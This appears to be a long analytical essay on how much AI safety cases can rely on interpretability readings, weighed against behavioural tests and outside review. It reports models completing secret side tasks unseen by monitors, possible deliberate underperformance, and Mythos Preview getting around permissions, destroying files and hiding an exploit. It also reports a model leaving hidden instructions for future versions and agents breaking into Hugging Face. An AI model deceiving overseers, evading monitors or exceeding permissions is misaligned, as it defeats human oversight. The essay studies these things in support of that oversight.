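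Most of the argument rests on what Mythos Preview cannot do. A model with a hidden aim would have to keep it out of its reasoning and actions through a very large amount of use, and Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview isn't good enough at keeping secrets to do that. In one set of tests, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When it wrote a long chain of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. These tests have weaknesses too, since the model might have done badly on purpose. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that the model would not attempt sabotage, and that conclusion would still hold without any of the feature readings in the update.

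A misaligned model might decide that it could not risk discovery and do nothing suspicious for months. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models, mainly because they are bad at acting covertly, but it also takes some reassurance from its limited work on their internals. A reliable reading of internals would be extremely valuable here, because such a model would behave just like a harmless one. However, Anthropic's current readings are probably least reliable in this case, because nobody has a confirmed example of such a model to test them on.

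In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated more explicitly which of its claims depend on others. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

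Anthropic bases the claim on tests in which models did badly at reasoning invisibly, at keeping things out of their chain of thought and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests, although he thinks the NLA evidence "provides some reassurance". The NLA readings therefore give the tests only modest support, but much of the report depends on the claim that the tests support. If an NLA missed a model's suspicion that it was being tested, this would weaken more of the argument than the report's few mentions of NLAs suggest.

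The August report divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each, the risk is the product

P × H × U

where P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that Anthropic's safeguards fail to prevent. The claim about covert capabilities lowers both P and U, because a model that can't hide would probably have shown its misalignment already and would probably be caught if it acted on it. If the claim is wrong, both numbers are too low.

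Suppose, using invented numbers, that the claim has a 10% chance of being false. If it is true, P is 1% and U is 10%; if it is false, P is 30% and U is 90%. Averaging P and U separately gives 3.9% and 18%, so the expected loss is about 0.7% of H. Multiplying them within each case before averaging gives 2.8% of H, four times as much. To avoid this underestimate, Anthropic has to estimate U on the assumption that the misalignment exists. Mowshowitz similarly argues that if widespread misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it and is unlikely to have prevented its effects, whereas Anthropic considers prevention somewhat likely.

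The summer's incidents gave reason to doubt every argument that relies on a clean assessment. In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test built around a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. That test should help with this fault, but the audits that missed it used both behavioural tests and feature readings, so a clean result from either should count only as weak evidence of safety.

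### A case built on inability

Scheming is when a model secretly works towards aims its developer doesn't share. In its 2025 safety case on scheming, Google DeepMind argues that the model is unable to scheme successfully, so DeepMind does not need to establish the model's aims or look at its features.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried using this case as one part of a larger one. One of them had already led a review of the original case. Their example was an invented company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, which work alongside people. Working through the larger case led them to withdraw a justification for trusting the oversight of the code. It also led them to ask whether the company might detect a problem but respond too late, whether the agent might become more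 capable during the period the safety case covers, and whether bad code might already be running in robots that customers have bought. Better readings of the agent's features would not answer any of these questions.

An argument from inability gets weaker as models improve. Grosse thought it was probably the cleanest argument for the models of 2024, and he wrote his sketches for the time when it would no longer work. Mythos Preview's improved ability to complete secret tasks suggests that this time is getting closer. The argument also fails if a model deliberately does badly on the tests. A developer worried about this may check the activations for signs of holding back, but its case then depends on feature readings.

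### The dispute over relying on internals

The best argument for relying on a model's internals is that a deceptive model can control all the other evidence. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that judging a model by its outward behaviour is a bit like looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would very likely find a wide range of faults in a model, and that developers could repeat after each attempt to fix them. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei was willing to bet on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The argument is stronger now than when he made it, because newer Claude models more often recognise that they are being tested.

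A feature reading is independent evidence only if it isn't subject to the same errors as the behavioural evidence. Some errors are probably shared, because NLAs are supposed to reveal information beyond the text but partly repeat it, and Claude models label features and grade results. Coverage of a model's features is also poor. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at about 3% or less. Doctors can check a scan against what a surgeon finds, but AI researchers can check a feature reading only against planted flaws and a few natural ones whose cause they later confirmed.

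In 2025 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against his earlier view that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He objected that supporters of this view hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. To rule out deception by studying a model's internals, researchers would need to know that they had not missed a mechanism for it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. Nanda doubts that human researchers will make either approach highly reliable for AI systems much more capable than people, though he leaves open that AIs doing the research might. He would use both as part of a portfolio of methods. Probes that take little compute could be a first filter, steering could make behavioural tests more informative, and internals could suggest explanations that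 researchers then check by other means.

This is sensible advice, but it works only if the parts of the portfolio fail on different models. Two checks that each miss 30% of dangerous models will together miss 9% if their errors are independent, and 30% if they miss the same models. Nanda expects checks of a model's internals to be valuable because their errors should differ from those of other methods. Developers could test this by running both kinds of check on the same model organisms and counting the flaws that both miss. Until they do, a safety case should not multiply the two miss rates. Developers who call their evidence a portfolio can also easily avoid stating how much each part contributes.

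Ryan Greenblatt would give internals the smallest role of the three. He argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that readings alone won't persuade people to do something costly, such as withdrawing a model. If a deception probe gave higher scores when researchers offered a model a fake chance to escape, he expects that this would not be enough, and that the evidence would have to end in behaviour that many people can understand. Researchers could use the probe to look for a situation where the model does something plainly bad. They could also use internals as minor or moderate support for one explanation of a bad action. He warns them not to search too hard, because with enough effort they might make any model look misaligned.

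One reply is that an unpersuasive reading can still be true. Redwood Research accepts this and suggests that staff who believe such a reading could adjust their precautions without waiting for everyone else. A harder problem is that a very capable model may do harm that people can't recognise as harm, even with an explanation. Greenblatt concedes that models could then get away with it. His rule doesn't help in that situation, which is the one Amodei hopes a scan could address.

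Greenblatt is also mainly concerned with evidence against a model, whereas a safety case often uses readings to clear one. An all-clear from a model's internals is harder to check than an alarm, because researchers can confirm an alarm by finding one serious bad act, while no single good act confirms that a model has no hidden aim. An all-clear is therefore a weaker basis for a decision.

For current tools, I would put the limit close to where Greenblatt puts it.

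The readings that have held up best, such as those used to explain the replies in Russian and the wrong area of the triangle, led researchers to training data they could check. Comparisons of behaviour did the most to overturn Anthropic's July account. A safety case can reasonably use readings as leads and as limited support for tests, but its conclusion should still follow if any one reading is wrong.

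### What to state with each reading

Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby published in 2021, gives objections a formal place. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the writers set out the positive argument, a negative account that challenges it, and the doubts that remain. For a feature reading, this means stating how strong a claim it makes, which controls support it, how often the method is known to be wrong, how far it is independent of the other evidence, and what would overturn it. Applied to the suppression experiment in the April update, the entry might look like this:

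| What to state | Suppression of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Level of claim | The model's behaviour depends partly on these directions. The experiment does not establish that the model then believed it was in real use. |
| Controls | The effect of equally strong steering along unrelated directions, on the same tests. |
| Known error rates | None for this setting. Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaves well only in tests. |
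| Independence | Independent of everyday staff use, but not of the automated audits, because it reuses their scenarios and graders. |
| What would overturn it | A model organism that misbehaves only when it takes a situation for real, and that still behaves well under suppression. |

Anthropic disclosed some of this information, including the lack of direct evidence, but readers have to collect it from different places. If it appeared next to the claim, someone condensing the argument would be less likely to leave it out.

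A safety case should make the weakest claim that the decision needs. Barrett and colleagues ask writers to identify their "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the purpose. "The model was hiding its tracks" may be true enough to justify an extra check on scripts that delete themselves, but it may not be true enough to justify retraining the model against deception.

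A developer could fill in every entry after it had already decided to release the model. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. To prevent this, before running the experiment, the developer should write down what evidence would overturn a reading. It should reopen the case if such evidence appears after release.

The person who makes the decision also has to understand the entries. Barrett and colleagues warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a safety case that looks coherent but that nobody understands. They propose that decision-makers write down what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. The decision-makers would also have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests for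 this but have not yet tried them.

One way to test whether a release decision depends on a feature reading is to ask the decision-maker, before release, what they would do if the "concealment" feature proved just as active on innocent clean-ups. If they would release the model anyway, the decision does not depend on the reading, but if they would stop the release, someone should first check how active the feature is on innocent clean-ups.

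## What follows when a decision rests on a wrong reading

A wrong reading matters most when it changes a decision. The example below uses invented numbers to show how wrong a method has to be before that happens.

### A worked example

A company has a new model in limited internal use and puts the chance that it has a serious hidden flaw at 1%. The company then applies a method that reads the model's activations. The method's developers say it catches 80% of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. Bayes' rule turns these rates into the chance of a flaw once the result is in:

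P(flaw | result) = P(flaw) × P(result | flaw) / P(result)

Counting gives the same answer. Of 10,000 models like this one, 100 have the flaw and 9,900 don't. The method raises an alarm on 80 of the flawed models and 495 of the sound ones, so 80 of the 575 alarms, or 13.9%, are correct. The other 9,425 models get an all-clear, and 20 of them, or about 0.21%, are flawed.

The company's decision should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a flawed model would be 199 times as bad as holding back a sound one, the company should release the model only if the chance of a flaw is below 1/(1 + 199), or 0.5%. If leaving a flawed model in limited use would be 19 times as bad as withdrawing a sound one, the company should withdraw the model if the chance of a flaw is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Between these two thresholds, it should keep the model in limited use and continue testing.

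Now suppose that the method is worse than its developers think:

| Situation | Chance of a flaw | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1% | Keep in limited use |
| All-clear, rates as stated | 0.21% | Release |
| All-clear, but the method catches only 20% of flaws | 0.84% | Keep in limited use |
| Alarm, rates as stated | 13.9% | Withdraw |
| Alarm, but the method accuses 30% of sound models | 2.6% | Keep in limited use |

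Both decisions reverse. With the true rates, the company should do what it would have done without the test.

The release is still justified if the true catch rate is above about 53%, and the withdrawal is still justified if the true false alarm rate is below about 15%. Some of the audits on planted flaws did worse than these thresholds. An AI agent with an NLA found the motive hidden in Haiku 3.5 in 12–15% of attempts, and the British auditors at first flagged all three models that had no planted flaw. Those audits used other methods on other flaws, so their rates should not be used directly in the formula, but they suggest that 20% and 30% are realistic.

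Overestimating the catch rate does more damage than the table shows. If the method catches only 20% of flaws, an alarm means a 3.9% chance of a flaw even when the false alarm rate really is 5%, so the withdrawal is also a mistake. A false alarm rate of 30% hardly affects the all-clear, which then leaves a 0.29% chance of a flaw. A company that can measure only one of the two rates well should probably measure the catch rate, although it is harder to measure because it requires models with known flaws.

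### Two tools that read the same activations

A company that gets an alarm from one tool will naturally try another. If both tools have the stated rates and make their mistakes independently, two alarms raise the chance of a flaw to 72%. But suppose the second tool flags 90% of the flawed models that the first one flags, and half of the sound ones. Two alarms then raise the chance to only about 23%. If every added tool always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 13.9%, however many the company adds.

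Tools that read the same activations are likely to share mistakes. A second tool helps against faults in the first, such as a bad label or an invented detail, but not when the activation represents the topic of the text and people take it for the model's intention.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a verbalizer and a probe to look for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Both tools clearly flagged some of the same transcripts, which made Anthropic more confident in those cases, and it presented four of them. The probe flagged the top 5% of its scores, and the verbalizer's results showed awareness of a test in at most 7.6% of the model's turns. At those rates, two unrelated tools would both flag up to about 0.4% of turns by chance, which is enough to make four examples easy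 to find. An overlap far above 0.4% would be much better evidence.

Disagreement between interpretability tools should also count as evidence. In one training session, Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the SAE showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That may well be right, but if Anthropic would have taken such a feature as confirmation, its absence should have made Anthropic somewhat less confident in the verbalizer's reading.

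### After a false all-clear

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, lists misleading confidence in a model's safety among the risks of incorrect or incomplete interpretations. Such confidence immediately leads more people to use the model, with fewer checks. Anthropic describes this happening with confidence that came from experience. Mythos Preview seemed so reliable that staff came to use it broadly, often with more powerful permissions and less frequent human involvement than earlier models. Wrongly interpreting a model as safe would have the same effect. The flaw that was missed would then have more opportunities to do harm, with fewer people watching.

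The all-clear also makes people less likely to find the mistake. When staff use feature scores to choose which transcripts to read, as Anthropic's did during training, they are likely to miss any behaviour that leaves the features inactive. A company may also stop running other tests. If it believes it has dealt with evaluation awareness, it has less reason to pay for more realistic tests, which are expensive to build.

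A wrongly cleared model may also help judge its successors. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview and rated how concerning they were. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models would collude to hide misalignment, but a grader with a blind spot can miss the same fault in the next model without any collusion.

Developers also judge later models partly by their conclusions about earlier ones. In its risk update, Anthropic argued that its earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous goals in use, so its training methods probably don't produce such goals. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card ranks that model's behaviour slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of most earlier Claude models. This ranking is informative only if Anthropic judged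 the top-ranked models correctly.

In the worked example, the company's starting figure of 1% might come from a series of earlier all-clears. If several of those were wrong and the true figure is 5%, an all-clear from a method that works as stated leaves a 1.1% chance of a flaw. That is more than twice the limit for release, although the company has made no mistake with the new model.

### After a false alarm

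Delay is the simplest harm a false alarm can cause, and often the smallest. OpenAI held back its early model GPT-2 because it didn't know what effects the release would have, and it could end the delay whenever it liked. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz considers GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but still thinks the concern was reasonable at the time. That concern had nothing to do with activations, but it shows that a reasonable decision can turn out to have been unnecessary.

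Retraining is harder to reverse, at least if the company doesn't keep the earlier version. Training against a trait the model never had leaves the real fault in place, may ruin the detector, and can change the model in unintended ways.

Anthropic has rules that partly guard against acting on a wrong reading. For subtle alignment problems, it retrains a model only once it is confident that it understands the cause. For example, when a model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, the company first showed that certain stylistic features of the prompts were causing the refusals, and then corrected an imbalance in the training data. It has not tried to correct some other problems, including models' tendency to report wrongdoing to outsiders, because it has not yet studied their causes closely enough.

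The company did retrain Mythos Preview, but it did so because early versions had got around permissions and destroyed files in use. The new exercises penalised this behaviour and gave no reward for finishing the task, so the model could not gain by doing the same thing more discreetly. The exercises would have made sense whatever the concealment features meant, which makes them a good response to an uncertain reading.

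Mistakenly accusing a model of malice in public does a different kind of damage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that scheming and confusion call for completely different responses. Scheming justifies raising an alarm and making comprehensive repairs, while confusion still needs a fix but is no reason to panic. A developer that announces scheming and later discovers the model was confused has misdirected its staff and the public, and will find it harder to persuade anyone to accept a burdensome precaution next time.

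In the worked example, with a false alarm rate of 30%, staff would investigate about 37 sound models for every flawed one. Most people would understandably stop trusting the alarms long before they reached the flawed model.

### How the caveats get lost

The decision-maker in the example knows the method's stated rates, but most people who hear about a feature reading get a sentence from a summary, or someone's retelling of it. The self-deleting exploit in Mythos Preview is a good case to follow because so many people retold it.

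Anthropic's detailed analysis of the model's internals includes at least three caveats: the company studied early versions of the model, the verbalizer may invent details, and the model's own explanation for the clean-up was plausible. The summary at the front of the alignment assessment includes the caveat about early versions but omits the one about the verbalizer. On the model's explanation, it states only that the model's text was ambiguous. It concludes that the early versions were aware of being deceptive.

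The press mostly used the stronger wording. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that the model appeared to reason strategically and then hide its actions from the user. Transformer wrote of the second cover-up that the model "knew exactly what it was doing". Huang, in a newsletter on AI agents, wrote that the internal analysis "confirmed what the behavior implied". The findings reached a policy audience three weeks after the release, when *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) listed them in a table of warning signs as "a clear sign" that a model can act harmfully while aware that the act is improper.

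| Account of the exploit | Early versions only | Tool may invent details | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, detailed analysis | Yes | Yes | Plausible |
| Anthropic, summary | Yes | No | Text was ambiguous |
| TechRadar | Yes | No | Plausible |
| Transformer | Yes | No | Treated as a lie |
| Verma and Tkeshelashvili | Yes | No | Missing |

Every account kept the caveat about early versions, probably because it is short and easy to understand. Anthropic's own summary omitted the caveat about the tool before any journalist saw it, so the press should not be blamed for most of the loss. A developer could prevent much of it by stating the tool's limits in the same sentence as the finding.

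Some retellings added claims that the evidence did not support. In the session where Mythos Preview emptied files it could not delete, Transformer blamed a forgetful user for the missing tool, although the cause was a bug in a training exercise. It also wrote that the model did what "it perceived as shameful", treating one active feature with a label about guilt as the model's feeling about the act. Verma and Tkeshelashvili listed the model's private suspicion of tests under "Scheming/Deception", but a model can suspect a test without planning anything.

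Readers who make their own digests also choose what to include. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* warns that "concerning" passages make up a larger share of it than of the model card itself. Few summaries include such a warning, though nearly all could.

Condensing a finding can also make it sound milder. Anthropic's detailed results give three measures of how often the model showed signs of recognising a test. Signs appeared in 7.6% of its turns, and another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Signs that the model did not put into words appeared in about 29% of conversations, with each branch of a test counted as a separate conversation. A majority of whole test transcripts contained some signs, perhaps partly because the later parts of some tests discussed the evaluation openly. The summary reports only the 29% figure and describes it as a share "of transcripts". TechRadar reported the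 7.6% figure as a share of "interactions", which most readers would take to mean conversations, so the suspicion looked about a quarter as common as it was.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili's recommendations are better supported than their table. They want companies to rely less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring and periodic renewal of permission. Their best argument is that the worst behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour check, which is true whatever the features meant.

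### The nearest decisions on record

No developer appears to have reported releasing or withdrawing a model because of one feature reading, though some may have made such decisions privately. The consequences described above are therefore partly inferred from smaller decisions that Anthropic has documented.

The clearest examples are automatic decisions. To watch for hackers misusing Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses probes that sort requests into three groups: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; risky ones with some innocent uses, such as developing exploits; and ones that are often innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not block requests from the few vetted partners who have this model. When it releases models with strong hacking skills to the public, it plans to block the first group and, in many or most cases, the second.

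Here a reading directly determines what happens, and the arrangement is sensible. The probes only have to recognise what a request is about, so the difference between a topic and an intention matters much less. Anthropic also adjusts the response to who is asking and how much harm a mistake would do. If a probe wrongly blocks a security engineer, the engineer will probably complain and the company can correct the mistake, whereas a misreading of a model's hidden aims produces no such complaint.

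Two other decisions relied on readings of what the model represented. Anthropic used its features to find some training problems, which it then fixed, and it judged the 29% figure low enough to trust its picture of the model's behaviour. The fixes were low-risk because people looked at the transcripts first. The judgement about the 29% figure is closer to the dangerous case, because it depended on the verbalizer missing little and supported a broad conclusion that other people went on to use. Anthropic had other evidence for that conclusion, including monitored internal use, so a mistake would have weakened it without overturning it.

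### Errors that can be undone

If a misread result delays a model, the company can still release it later, but it cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download. Between these extremes, how much the company can undo depends largely on how quickly it notices the mistake. Anthropic expects that it could reverse most harm from a model that tampered with its safety research if it caught the tampering reasonably quickly. It considers monitoring after the fact unsuitable for actions it could not recover from, and relies instead on measures that block them. Public claims are also hard to undo. Anthropic took about six weeks to withdraw its July claim about what Claude believed, and a correction may not reach everyone who read the original.

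A company can therefore protect a decision from a wrong reading by choosing an option it can reverse. In the worked example, suppose the company first releases the model to a small group, which cuts the harm from a hidden flaw to a tenth but brings only half the benefit of a full release. The limit for going ahead rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The company could then go ahead after the all-clear even if the method catches only 20% of flaws, because the true chance of a flaw, 0.84%, is below the new limit.

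Several papers propose rules for deciding under this kind of uncertainty. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) compares an AI system to a financial adviser whose fees the client would rather not pay. It can be rational to delegate some kinds of task to a moderately misaligned system if the system is accurate enough or can do enough that people can't. This suggests deciding task by task rather than waiting for a verdict on the whole model. The comparison works less well for a model that behaves perfectly until it has something important to gain, because its record on small tasks would be a poor guide to how it would behave on large ones.

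*Friend or Foe* (2025) deals with that possibility more directly. It considers a designer who asks an AI to help decide who should get a treatment. The designer has to choose how much discretion to allow and what information to share before knowing whether the AI is aligned. The designer can check the AI's predictions against established data, but a misaligned AI can pass that check and still give harmful advice. A reliable feature reading would therefore be very valuable, but an unreliable one could lead the designer to give a misaligned AI the freedom intended for an aligned one.

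Setting the thresholds requires a judgement about what matters. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) points out that any safeguard that blocks actions based on predicted harm has to trade false alarms against rare catastrophes, and calls this choice inherently value-laden. The 199 and 19 in the example are choices of this kind. If a company sets them privately, outsiders cannot tell whether it released a model because the evidence was good or because it cared little about the harm. Barrett and colleagues say that more critical decisions need more rigorous justification, and use aviation to show how large the increase in rigour can be.

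Google DeepMind's interpretability team would instead have researchers gather evidence about one specific incident, and does not expect internals to prove that a model is safe in general. The arithmetic supports this. When a company screens a model that has done nothing wrong, the starting chance of a flaw is low and most alarms are false. Suppose the model has already put a security hole into important code, and investigators give deliberate sabotage a 30% chance. An alarm from the poor method, which flags 30% of innocent models, raises this to 53%, compared with 2.6% in the screening example. A 53% chance would justify taking away the model's access to the code while someone investigates, but not announcing that the model is a saboteur.

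## Outside review and the law on overstated safety evidence

Anyone who investigates a model because of an alarm also has to check the alarm, but hardly anyone outside the company can. To repeat a feature reading, a researcher needs the model's activations, the trained tool that read them and the transcripts they came from. Developers rarely publish any of these for their commercial models. For example, the Mythos Preview card reports that a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model cleaned up after its exploit, but readers can't find out how active the feature is during innocent clean-ups.

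The checks an outside reviewer can run depend on their access. With only the transcripts, a reviewer can compare the verbalizer's conclusion with that of a text-only reader. If they can also steer the model, they can repeat a suppression experiment with stricter controls. Measuring how often a detector misses deception requires access to the detector and a model organism.

### Reviews before the autumn of 2026

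Most outside evaluators used to work with finished models and whatever documents the developer chose to share. In 2025 METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public information it could publish. An evaluator can use raw chains of thought to see what a model wrote, but not to check whether a developer has read the model's activations correctly.

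Government testers have had trouble checking much simpler claims. OpenAI's testers concluded that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute couldn't properly test that final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. The institute got more information from Anthropic over the Mythos 5 incident, when the two exchanged transcripts.

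During the summer, evaluators began working inside OpenAI. METR (2026) investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI requested redactions and gave other feedback, and in response METR corrected mistakes and changed the structure, emphasis and tone of its report. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not try to confirm its contents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Outside reviewers checking a feature reading could easily come to rely on models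 in the same way, with one set of models grading another's labels because nobody has time to read the transcripts.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to test its internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

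### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access much closer to that of its own staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

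Anthropic can still ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The architecture restriction might cover an argument about which layer an NLA should read, but METR could tell readers that it had removed architectural details.

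Anthropic's outside evaluators fall into three tiers, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A system card that mentions an outside review should also give its tier, because "externally reviewed" could describe a review that Anthropic could have stopped from being published.

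The published terms don't mention activations or trained interpretability tools. If Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use them, METR presumably can too. METR could then ask for the failures behind a published success, such as readings that predicted a cause in the training data nobody found.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Zvi Mowshowitz's long extracts from OpenAI's announcement.

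| Assessor | What it examines | Access relevant to internals | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
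| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought and some of Transluce's own tools | No results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Analysis of internals on Goodfire's own platform | Lessons and findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Only Goodfire's terms explicitly include analysing a model's internals, and its main audience is the company it is assessing. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do excellent work on those terms, but hiring help to debug its models does not give a developer an independent check on what it publishes about them.

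Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they can examine relevant code and datasets, read the reasoning traces and rewards from training runs, and query intermediate versions of models. They have a specific reason to look there, because OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, poses a security risk or is protected as intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable.

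Apollo's terms on conversations matter for feature readings because the engineers who built a detector usually know where it fails. One of them might mention in conversation that the "deception" feature is active on half of all shell scripts. Apollo could not publish that unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to attest to it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

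Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results from internal-only models. If Transluce discovered through such a model that one of OpenAI's tests could not detect deception, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings, but it could not publish the result.

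### The objections

Most critics start from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The NPR story, republished by WXPR as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

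Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. Under that proposal, outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

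By early December the dispute involved one of the assessors, Apollo. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access and that Apollo could request more. Neither man publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

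An inconclusive report would still be useful if it explained which missing evidence made it inconclusive, and Apollo has the right to publish that explanation. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers the collaborations a reasonable first step towards broader ones. But none of the four agreements clearly lets an outsider take a published feature reading, run the same tool on new cases and publish how often it was wrong.

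### What a real check would need

Apollo Research argued for that kind of access before it went to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as the main reason. In Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, researchers edited the o3 model's reasoning. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can't run this experiment.

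The paper recommends giving outside evaluators activations, raw chains of thought, versions of a model with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. If a developer steers a model to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Fine-tuning would probably do the most to expose an overstated interpretability result, because an outsider could train the model to deceive in a particular way and check whether the developer's detector catches it, without waiting for the developer to try.

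Apollo trusts interpretability readings too much. It cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview showed unverbalised evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for verbalised awareness, as an early example of what deeper access can accomplish. The 6.5% figure comes from tools whose error rate in that setting is unknown, so it mainly supports letting outsiders examine those tools. Apollo also says activations are harder than outputs to suppress through training, but that offers little protection if a developer trains against the detector itself.

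### One claim, three developers

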